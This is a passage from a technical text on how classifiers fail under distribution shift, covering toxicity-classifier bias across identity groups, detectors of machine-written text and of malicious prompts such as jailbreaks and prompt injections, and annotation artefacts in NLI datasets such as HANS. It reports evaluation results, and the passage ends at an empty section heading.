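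Ordinary training encourages a classifier to treat mentions of some identity groups as a sign of toxicity, because the two are correlated in the training data and using the correlation reduces the average loss. But more than 70% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are not toxic.

There is also some evidence that the imbalance in the training data causes the problem. Perspective's developers added harmless examples containing certain identity words, and Borkan and colleagues compared the classifier before and after. They tested both versions on 77,000 simple sentences, generated from templates, in which each identity word appeared in both toxic and harmless statements. False alarms for the word "gay" became less common but did not disappear. On real comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

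### From subgroup AUC to worst-group accuracy

Borkan and colleagues measured the bias with AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. They used three versions for each identity group:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that do not mention the group with non-toxic comments that do. A low value points to false alarms.
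- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments that do not mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value points to misses.

Before Perspective was trained on the extra data, it had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for the word "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It could separate toxic from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly, but it scored a harmless sentence with the word higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in the later version.

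This example also shows how subgroup AUC can mislead. A score of 0.98 is only useful if a website sets a separate threshold for comments that contain the word, and a website would normally use one threshold for all comments. Koh and colleagues give this reason for avoiding subgroup AUCs in WILDS. Partly for simplicity, they use worst-group accuracy instead of the complicated score from a competition based on the original data, which combined several AUCs. BPSN and BNSP AUC don't have the threshold problem because they compare scores across groups.

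Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold for labeling a comment toxic, so flagging more comments can raise the score even if the classifier gets no better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

### Sixteen overlapping groups

The WILDS version, CivilComments-WILDS, contains 448,000 comments: 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. The three sets come from different articles. Koh and colleagues divide the comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups. If they grouped comments by identity alone, a classifier could have the same accuracy on two identities even if its errors were mostly false alarms for one and mostly missed toxic comments for the other.

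The groups overlap, because a comment that mentions both Black and LGBTQ people belongs to both groups. Many comments mention no identity, but they still count towards the average. All the identities appear in the training data, so this is a subpopulation shift.

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT five times with each training method:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
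|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, two labels | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Group DRO, labels × mention of Black people | 89.9 | 70.0 |

With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was low because the model classified many toxic comments as non-toxic. Accuracy was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions, and toxic comments, which are a minority of the data, generally had lower accuracy than non-toxic ones. (The 56.0% in the table is slightly lower because it averages the worst group of each run, which can differ between runs.) Rebalancing the labels, which uses no information about identity, raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. So a good part of the original gap was due to the shortage of toxic examples rather than to identity words.

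Adding identity information hardly helped. The best Group DRO variant beat simple rebalancing by 0.8 points, less than its standard deviation across runs (2.0 points). Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, did no better than the other Group DRO models.

### False alarms and misses

Koh and colleagues also report accuracy for each group under the two-label version of Group DRO. The table below shows these results as error rates, along with the share of test comments in each row that are toxic, calculated from their counts.

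| Comments mentioning | Share toxic (%) | Non-toxic comments flagged (%) | Toxic comments missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 31.5 | 27.8 | 20.4 |
| White people | 28.2 | 26.6 | 21.2 |
| LGBTQ people | 27.5 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| Muslims | 23.3 | 19.3 | 27.9 |
| Men | 15.4 | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Other religions | 14.9 | 12.6 | 28.0 |
| Women | 13.8 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| Christians | 9.4 | 7.4 | 30.8 |

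False alarms are most common for comments that mention Black, White or LGBTQ people. Misses are most common for comments that mention one of the three religious identities, though miss rates vary less between groups. Ranking the groups by false-alarm rate gives the same order as ranking them by their share of toxic comments, except for men and other religions. The classifier could be treating a mention of a group as evidence of toxicity, in proportion to how often such comments are toxic. Another possible explanation is that heated subjects produce more borderline comments, which are hard to classify whatever words they contain.

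The group with the lowest accuracy also depends on the classifier. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) examines one whose lowest accuracy on the same benchmark is 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. Its main problem is therefore flagging non-toxic comments as toxic, whereas the main problem with ordinary training in WILDS was missed toxic comments.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) shows that a training method can improve one measure of bias and worsen others. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments examples, with and without extra weight for rare combinations of identity and label. For comments that mention white people, the extra weight raised BPSN AUC from 0.780 to 0.884 but lowered BNSP AUC from 0.948 to 0.830. Subgroup AUC didn't change, so the classifier got no better at telling toxic from harmless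 comments within the group. The test set has only 276 comments in this group, but BPSN AUC rose and BNSP AUC fell for every identity with enough data to measure both.

BPSN AUC rose, but serious false alarms became more common for comments that mention white people. Most harmless comments in this group got lower scores, but the share scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. At a threshold of 0.5, the group's error rate was 21.7 percentage points higher than the rate for comments that mention no identity, up from 19.9.

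Some of the false alarms are easy to understand. For example, Surana quotes a comment that compares how often the police shoot white and Black people. The comment is labeled non-toxic, but the ordinarily trained classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.68.

### What the error rates leave open

The groups are too small to measure how much performance drops on the target distribution. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the performance gap may partly reflect noisier labels, since annotators may disagree more about comments that mention some groups.

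Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found this kind of disagreement in *ModelCitizens*, a set of about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Half the ratings came from members of the group in question and half from other people. Most of the posts came with an invented conversation. The two sets of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. Disagreement was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people, two of the three groups with the most false alarms in WILDS. Some of those false alarms could therefore be comments that people would also disagree about. The posts were machine-generated, so the rate may differ for real comments.

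Suvarna and colleagues used the group members' ratings as the correct labels and found that existing moderation systems averaged 63.6% accuracy. Since 40% of the posts are toxic, labelling every post harmless would score about 60%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned on these ratings scored 5.5 points higher than OpenAI's o4-mini. One would expect training on the target's own labelling rules to give this advantage, although the fine-tuned model also saw similar posts during training.

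Even with perfect labels, equal error rates would not guarantee equal treatment. In the WILDS results, the false-alarm rate is 27.8% for comments that mention Black people and 7.4% for those that mention Christians, which looks much worse for the first group. But consider the comments that the classifier flags:

- Black people: about 927 false alarms and 1,223 correct flags, so 43% of flags are wrong.
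- Christians: about 895 false alarms and 872 correct flags, so 51% of flags are wrong.

Measured by the share of its flags that are wrong, the classifier is less reliable for comments about Christians, because so few of them are toxic. If it had the same false-alarm and miss rates for both groups, the difference in that share would be even larger. A website's operators have to decide whether unequal error rates or unequal shares of wrong flags matter more, and they can't use worst-group accuracy to decide.

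Koh and colleagues also mention that most of the comments date from a single year, so the data provides little information about new kinds of abuse. They add that comments mentioning a particular combination of identities are too rare to measure accuracy on them reliably.

### Other platforms and other definitions

Toxicity classifiers often do badly on data from a platform they were not trained on. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, see reason to doubt that the field's models transfer, because its research concentrates on single platforms. However, data from a new source usually also follows different labelling rules, as with the paired review datasets.

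Surana's classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on Civil Comments but only 0.564, barely above chance, on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Surana counted only hate speech as positive, so an insulting post that attacks no group would count as negative, although it fits the definition of toxicity that the classifier learned from Civil Comments. Even a classifier that applied that definition perfectly would therefore not get a perfect score on HateXplain.

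Under Surana's rule, 30.9% of the HateXplain test posts are positive. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges the offensive posts into the hate class, which makes 59% positive. Comparing the scores of Surana's classifier under both rules would show how much of the collapse comes from the definition.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services on several datasets in 2024. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments but 70.2% on HateXplain. Amazon's service fell from 97.4% to 75.1%, while OpenAI's scored 86.9% on Civil Comments and 87.3% on HateXplain. OpenAI's result suggests that the drops can't be explained by HateXplain's difficulty or poor labelling alone. Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments, which comes from the same developer. Hartmann and colleagues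 also kept only the Civil Comments items on which all annotators agreed, which made that test unusually easy.

### Language models on matched sentences

Newer moderation systems are often language models that read a policy in their prompt, and their accuracy still varies between groups. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports accuracies in detecting toxicity from 41% to 100% across target groups for a selection of such models. As in WILDS, though, the posts about each group are different, so posts about some groups may be harder to classify.

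Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed this problem by changing only the identity word. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a challenge set for hate speech, and filled each one with seven groups in turn. For every group they calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

In a September 2026 test, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash all had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful items) above 95%. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanation called the statement personal or denied that it targeted a group,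 while its explanation for the same sentence about another group cited protected status. One such sentence was "I really can't stand women like you."

HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the prompt reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. So changing the wording of a definition can produce a gap between groups even when the texts stay the same.

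On the full HateCheck challenge set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On matched templates, the gap was only 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups, so most of the apparent gap came from the choice of test items. Short templates are a poor guide to how often these errors occur in real comments, but they are much better than WILDS at separating the effect of the identity from the difficulty of the text.

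### When the author matters

Reclaimed slurs are difficult to classify because the correct label can depend on who is speaking, which CivilComments-WILDS does not record. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models, including GPT-4o, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with these judgments was poor, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 overall. Nearly every score was negative for the slur reclaimed in Black communities.

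The test was harder for the models than for the annotators, who were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderation system normally receives only the text, so concept shift occurs if the share of authors who belong to the group changes between platforms. Guessing the author's identity from the text is also risky. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that markers of a speaker's ethnicity could change a language model's hate-speech label, though less often in larger models.

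Chance and Chang also told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language does not break the rules. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it flagged fewer reclaimed posts but may miss more abuse.

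## Detectors of machine-written text and malicious prompts on unseen datasets

How researchers draw the test set matters a great deal for two kinds of classifier that spread along with language models. Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document, and teachers and publishers use them to check submissions. Malicious-prompt detectors screen the input to a language model and flag requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in an email or web page that the model is processing).

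### AUROC and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

A detector gives each item a score, and its operator flags items that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of positive items flagged, but also the false-alarm rate, the share of negative items flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC (called AUC in the toxicity studies), is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half.

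AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector gives every human essay 0.97 and every machine-written essay 0.99, its AUROC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every human essay as machine-written. Many studies therefore also report recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. Researchers find the threshold that flags 1% of the negative test items, then report the share of positive items above it. This still overstates performance in practice, because an operator facing unfamiliar text has no labels for finding that threshold.

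### Machine-written text on new topics and new benchmarks

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on four benchmarks: IntelLabs (peer reviews), MAGE (ten kinds of text from 27 language models), FAID (academic writing) and MIRAGE (five domains, 17 models). These plain detectors roughly matched or beat the specialised ones published with the benchmarks, so they reasonably represent detectors of that type.

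On MAGE's ordinary test set, the detector had an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 80.1% at 1% false alarms. Shen and colleagues then trained on nine of the ten topics and tested on the tenth, with the same language models on both sides:

| Held-out topic | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate posts (CMV) | 0.987 | 86.6 |
| Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | 0.975 | 69.2 |
| Stories from prompts (WP) | 0.971 | 55.2 |
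| Reddit explanations (ELI5) | 0.957 | 66.2 |
| Scientific writing (SciGen) | 0.953 | 72.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 50.8 |
| News (TLDR) | 0.933 | 62.6 |
| Everyday scenarios (HellaSwag) | 0.930 | 60.2 |
| Very short stories (ROCStories) | 0.865 | 37.4 |
| BBC news (XSum) | 0.825 | 27.4 |
| Average | 0.934 | 58.8 |

XSum may simply be a hard topic. There is no score on XSum alone for a detector trained on it, so this can't be ruled out. The recall figures are also noisy, because each topic's threshold depends on the five highest-scoring of its 500 human test texts.

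Moving to another benchmark usually cost far more. In the next table, each cell gives AUROC, with recall at 1% false alarms in parentheses:

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 (99.9%) | 0.533 (3.4%) | 0.785 (34.0%) | 0.752 (26.2%) |
| MAGE | 0.931 (52.9%) | 0.982 (80.1%) | 0.718 (3.8%) | 0.787 (24.2%) |
| FAID | 0.949 (83.2%) | 0.551 (3.5%) | 0.997 (92.4%) | 0.828 (37.5%) |
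| MIRAGE | 0.995 (89.1%) | 0.605 (11.9%) | 0.920 (4.2%) | 0.976 (78.4%) |

As with the film reviews, averaging over all directions cancels out differences in difficulty. On average, AUROC drops by 0.21 and recall by about 57 points, though differences in labelling might explain part of the drop.

Detectors don't always perform worse on a new benchmark. The MAGE detector did slightly better on HC3, a collection of early ChatGPT answers, than on MAGE itself, with an average AUROC of 0.988 and a recall of 89.6%.

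Shen and colleagues also pooled training data from several benchmarks and tested on the one left out. Their best pooled detectors had an AUROC of 0.997 on IntelLabs, 0.868 on MIRAGE, 0.828 on FAID and 0.610 on MAGE. On FAID, a detector trained only on MIRAGE's 1,000 training examples did better (0.920). This may be because MIRAGE's training set pairs human texts with versions polished by GPT-3.5, so a classifier cannot rely much on differences in subject. A little data from the target helped more reliably. Adapting a second detector with ten labelled examples per class from the held-out MAGE topic, and combining it with the first, raised average recall from 58.8% to 69.0%.

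### Extreme scores for human writing

The detector scored 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written texts from the ten held-out MAGE topics. It gave 99.4% of them a probability of machine authorship either below about 0.05 or above about 0.95, but only 69% of these classifications were correct. It scored 3,019 of the human texts, or 60.4%, at 0.95 or higher. By these counts, human texts made up more than 95% of the errors at these extreme probabilities.

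AUROC stays high because most machine-written texts score even closer to 1 than human texts do. A threshold in a tiny interval near 1 may separate the two groups fairly well, but finding it would require human texts on the new topic. The same pattern appeared on four further datasets with text by GPT-4, where AUROC fell only from 0.982 to 0.969 while accuracy averaged over the two classes fell from 89.2% to 76.0%.

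Ordinary training probably encourages these scores. Once a network separates nearly all its training examples, it can still reduce the loss by pushing their scores towards 0 and 1. The training data contain no examples from unfamiliar topics, so extreme scores on those topics don't increase the loss, even when they are wrong. This poor calibration is a separate problem from poor ranking.

### Malicious prompts and the identity of the dataset

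Fomin found a similar gap for malicious prompts. The classifier is a linear probe, a logistic regression that turns Llama 3.1 8B's activations (its internal numerical state) at the end of the user's message into a probability that the prompt is malicious. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means the chance that a harmless prompt scores higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

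Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy by dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset held out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset (prompt injections) | 80.2 | 77.7 |
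| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. Results also varied within one type of attack. The held-out probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain harmful requests.

A classifier can easily learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, and leave-one-dataset-out testing is meant to block this shortcut. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. For example, the password-extraction prompts are all malicious and all come with the same system message, so a classifier can label them from that message alone.

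Mixed datasets can create subtler shortcuts. Fomin looked for them with a retention score for each feature j:

r_j = min over i of w_j(without dataset i) / w_j(all datasets)

Here w_j is the weight the classifier gives the feature. A score near 1 means the weight persists whichever dataset is removed, and a score near 0 means it depended on one of them. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 scored below 0.5. Six of these fired noticeably more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like real signs of an attack.

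It is less certain that such shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 features changed average AUROC by only 0.001, and removing the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset partly overlaps with information about harm, but does not claim that the shortcuts explain the loss. Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap either, because a 12.5-point accuracy gap remains on five datasets with mixed labels.

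Part of the fall to 0.912 may also come from pooling scores from a different classifier for each held-out dataset, since those scores are not necessarily on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) avoided some of this by ranking each held-out set of attacks against one shared pool of harmless prompts. On AdvBench, its basic probes had an AUROC of 0.983 with Llama and 0.980 with Gemma, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the Llama probe caught 77.7% of the attacks and the Gemma probe caught 21.0%. The Llama probe's recall averaged 31% over nine datasets. At that average recall, if one prompt in a thousand were malicious, the probe would raise about 32 false alarms for every attack it caught.

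### New topics, generators and collectors

FAID tests the effects of new generators and new kinds of writing separately, whereas most benchmarks mix them. Shen and colleagues' detector classified texts as human, machine or collaborative with 93.7% accuracy on familiar data. Accuracy fell only to 92.7% on text from new generators, but to 72.7% when the texts changed from academic writing to English-test essays. After further training on similar essays, accuracy rose to 91.5%, so the essays themselves weren't much harder to classify.

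New generators can make detection harder. The score of an older detector, LLM-DetectAIve, fell from 94.3% to 75.7% on new generators. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a detector trained on one corpus missed 23.25% of texts by GPT-5.2, while a detector trained on another missed 3.42%. On DeepSeek V3.2, the first detector did better, missing 0.76% of texts compared with 3.51% for the second. These tests contain no human text, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that using the same generators in training and testing mattered more than how researchers prompted them.

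For detectors of malicious prompts, the nearest equivalent of a new generator is a new type of attack. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had evidently helped with the other.

Differences in how data is collected can affect a detector even when the topic and generator stay the same. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of line breaks, with no access to the words. On ten sets of scientific documents, its macro-F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over both classes) was between 0.833 and 0.997. In one set of abstracts, checking for a double space was 99% accurate, because the human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files and the machine-written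 ones had none. In another collection, only machine-written texts had line breaks, so a detector that had learned the rule from the first set would reverse the labels. Standardising the format before training reduced the average loss on other benchmarks from 0.32 to 0.22.

Some machine-written text can be recognized by its wording. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) found simple patterns, such as an opening "Sure!", in 98.5% of the Claude texts in the DetectRL benchmark.

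Collectors also disagree about what counts as machine-written. FAID has a separate label for collaborative text, which Shen and colleagues counted as machine-written when they needed a binary score, and MIRAGE counts polished human text as machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme definition that counts human text as AI prose after any edit by a language model, even in a set where the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. The same verdict on a lightly edited essay can therefore be wrong under one definition and correct under the other, which is concept shift.

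### Which protocol predicts performance in use

None of these studies tests how well several protocols predict later performance in use, so any ranking of the protocols is a judgement. A random split is suitable only when future text will come from the same sources through the same pipeline. Holding out a topic tests less than most operators need, because the generators and the collector stay the same. Holding out whole datasets is the better default. Fomin warns that it still understates the drop in performance when the datasets share methods, and that it can overstate or understate the drop when they don't resemble real traffic.

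A useful additional test is to run the detector, with its threshold fixed in advance, on harmless text from the intended setting. Shire and Kim (2026) ran a similar test for prompt injections in *PIDS-Bench*. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its own test split flagged about a third of harmless prompts from public collections. They had chosen prompts on security-related subjects, so the rate in ordinary traffic would be lower. Adding tricky harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained.

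Documents from before ChatGPT are useful for testing detectors of machine-written text because they can be reliably labelled as human-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used old application essays and found very low false-alarm rates for the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI raised the rates considerably. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reported less favourable results: 9% to 15% of academic abstracts were flagged, though some of the recent ones may have had AI help.

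Current detectors do much better across benchmarks than Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 and a prompted Gemini 4 Carbon on 24 benchmarks and found that each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human-written texts, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer. Both systems may have been trained on some of these public benchmarks, but accuracy on newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

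A held-out dataset is little help if it lacks the kind of shift the detector will face in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One design missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed among whole code repositories in very long prompts, a failure that held-out datasets of short prompts would not have revealed. The same design missed 1.3% of the long attacks when its training data included long prompts, so the attacks were detectable.

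## Natural language inference across genres and without word-overlap shortcuts

Natural language inference (NLI) datasets also contain clues to the labels, left by the way researchers collect the data. The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Classifiers trained on one genre of premise usually do about as well on another, but they can fail almost completely on simple sentence pairs where a shortcut does not work. This section covers the four English datasets that provide most of this evidence. The GLUE-X and BOSS suites and the translated NLI benchmarks build on these datasets or resemble them.

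### Image captions and ten genres

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are captions of photos from Flickr. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

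Because SNLI's captions describe photos, its workers could assume that both captions in a pair described the same scene. Without that assumption, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" would not contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", since the sentences could be about different boats. A model that learns this convention may predict too many contradictions on data where the two sentences can describe different events.

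Captions are short and rarely mention beliefs, obligations or the order of events. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres. Five genres appear in training: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. The "matched" test set uses these genres, and the "mismatched" test set uses five others: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and short articles about language.

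The change of genre made almost no difference. ESIM, an LSTM-based network that predates pretrained transformers, scored 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched one. Differences between genres within each test were much larger. ESIM scored lowest on Slate, at 67.9%, even though Slate was in the training data, and it reached 74.7% on the unseen genre of letters.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same with a narrower training set. They trained BERT Base only on telephone speech, and it scored 81.4% on telephone speech, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. MultiNLI's public development set has 2,000 examples of each genre, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these differences are barely distinguishable from noise. MultiNLI has no training examples of letters or face-to-face conversations, so nobody can use it to measure the target drop for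 either genre.

MultiNLI's genre shift is also milder than it sounds, because only the premises come from the ten genres. The same pool of 387 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre, with similar instructions, so any habits in their writing carry over to the mismatched test.

Moving between datasets costs more. When Williams and colleagues tested a MultiNLI-trained ESIM on SNLI, it scored 60.7%, while an SNLI-trained ESIM scored 86.7%. In the earlier notation:

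- source drop = 72.3 − 60.7 = 11.6
- target drop = 86.7 − 60.7 = 26.0

The source drop is less than half the target drop because SNLI is the easier dataset for a model trained on it. Different label definitions are an unlikely explanation. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that the two datasets used very similar instructions. But part of the 26 points may reflect an undesirable advantage, because a model trained on SNLI can learn the quirks of SNLI's writers, which are surprisingly informative about the labels.

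### Predicting the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier that never receives the premise. If the labels depended only on how the two sentences relate, it could do no better than always guessing the most frequent label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained one with fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used an LSTM. Both did far better than guessing:

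| Test data | Most frequent label (%) | fastText, hypothesis only (%) | LSTM, hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The baselines do nearly as well on the mismatched genres as on the matched ones, so a model that relies on the same clues would also show little drop on the mismatched genres.

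Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artefacts. To find them, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

In SNLI, some words appear with one label much more often than they would by chance. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, because workers often made a caption vaguer to keep it true. Added details such as "tall" or "sad" are associated with neutral. "Nobody" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction, as is "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. The instructions to workers may have encouraged some of these patterns, since their example of entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors".

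Length also helps predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. But no single word is very common, so a classifier has to combine many weak clues to reach 67% accuracy.

Some of this information is legitimate. Poliak and colleagues accept that knowledge of the world may help a model judge a hypothesis without its premise. They also found that the problem varies by dataset. Their hypothesis-only baseline beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten NLI datasets and matched it on the other four.

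Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full models depend on artefacts by dividing each test set into "easy" items, which fastText got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

This gap probably overstates the dependence. Mislabeled items are more likely to end up in the hard set, because following a clue to the true label then counts as an error. fastText also scores zero on the hard items by construction, so a model that scores 72.7% on them must be getting a lot of information elsewhere, presumably from the premise.

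### HANS and three syntactic shortcuts

A model that uses the premise can still rely on a shortcut. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. When all of a hypothesis's words occur in the premise, predicting entailment would therefore be right about 96% of the time.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the challenge set HANS to detect this shortcut and two narrower versions of it:

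- The **lexical overlap** heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.
- The **subsequence** heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- The **constituent** heuristic assumes that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure.

Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction. A three-label model's neutral and contradiction predictions both count as non-entailment.

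BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic happened to be right:

| Heuristic | Example where it fails | BERT, heuristic right (%) | BERT, heuristic wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 99 | 4 |
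| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 98 | 16 |

The separate columns show that BERT's errors are systematic, although its average accuracy over all six cells, about 55%, is close to what guessing would give. BERT got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis only swaps the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

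Ordinary training permits this because few examples contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 MultiNLI training pairs that contradict it and 2,158 that support it. The full training set has 392,702 pairs, so a model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. Its accuracy on a test set with the same distribution would also barely fall.

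Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes don't suggest that they rely on word overlap as models do. The crowd workers' HANS figures exclude 105 of 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions.

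The 16% is evidence that BERT relied on the shortcut, but like any challenge-set score, it is not an estimate of the model's accuracy on new genres.

### A hundred runs of the same model

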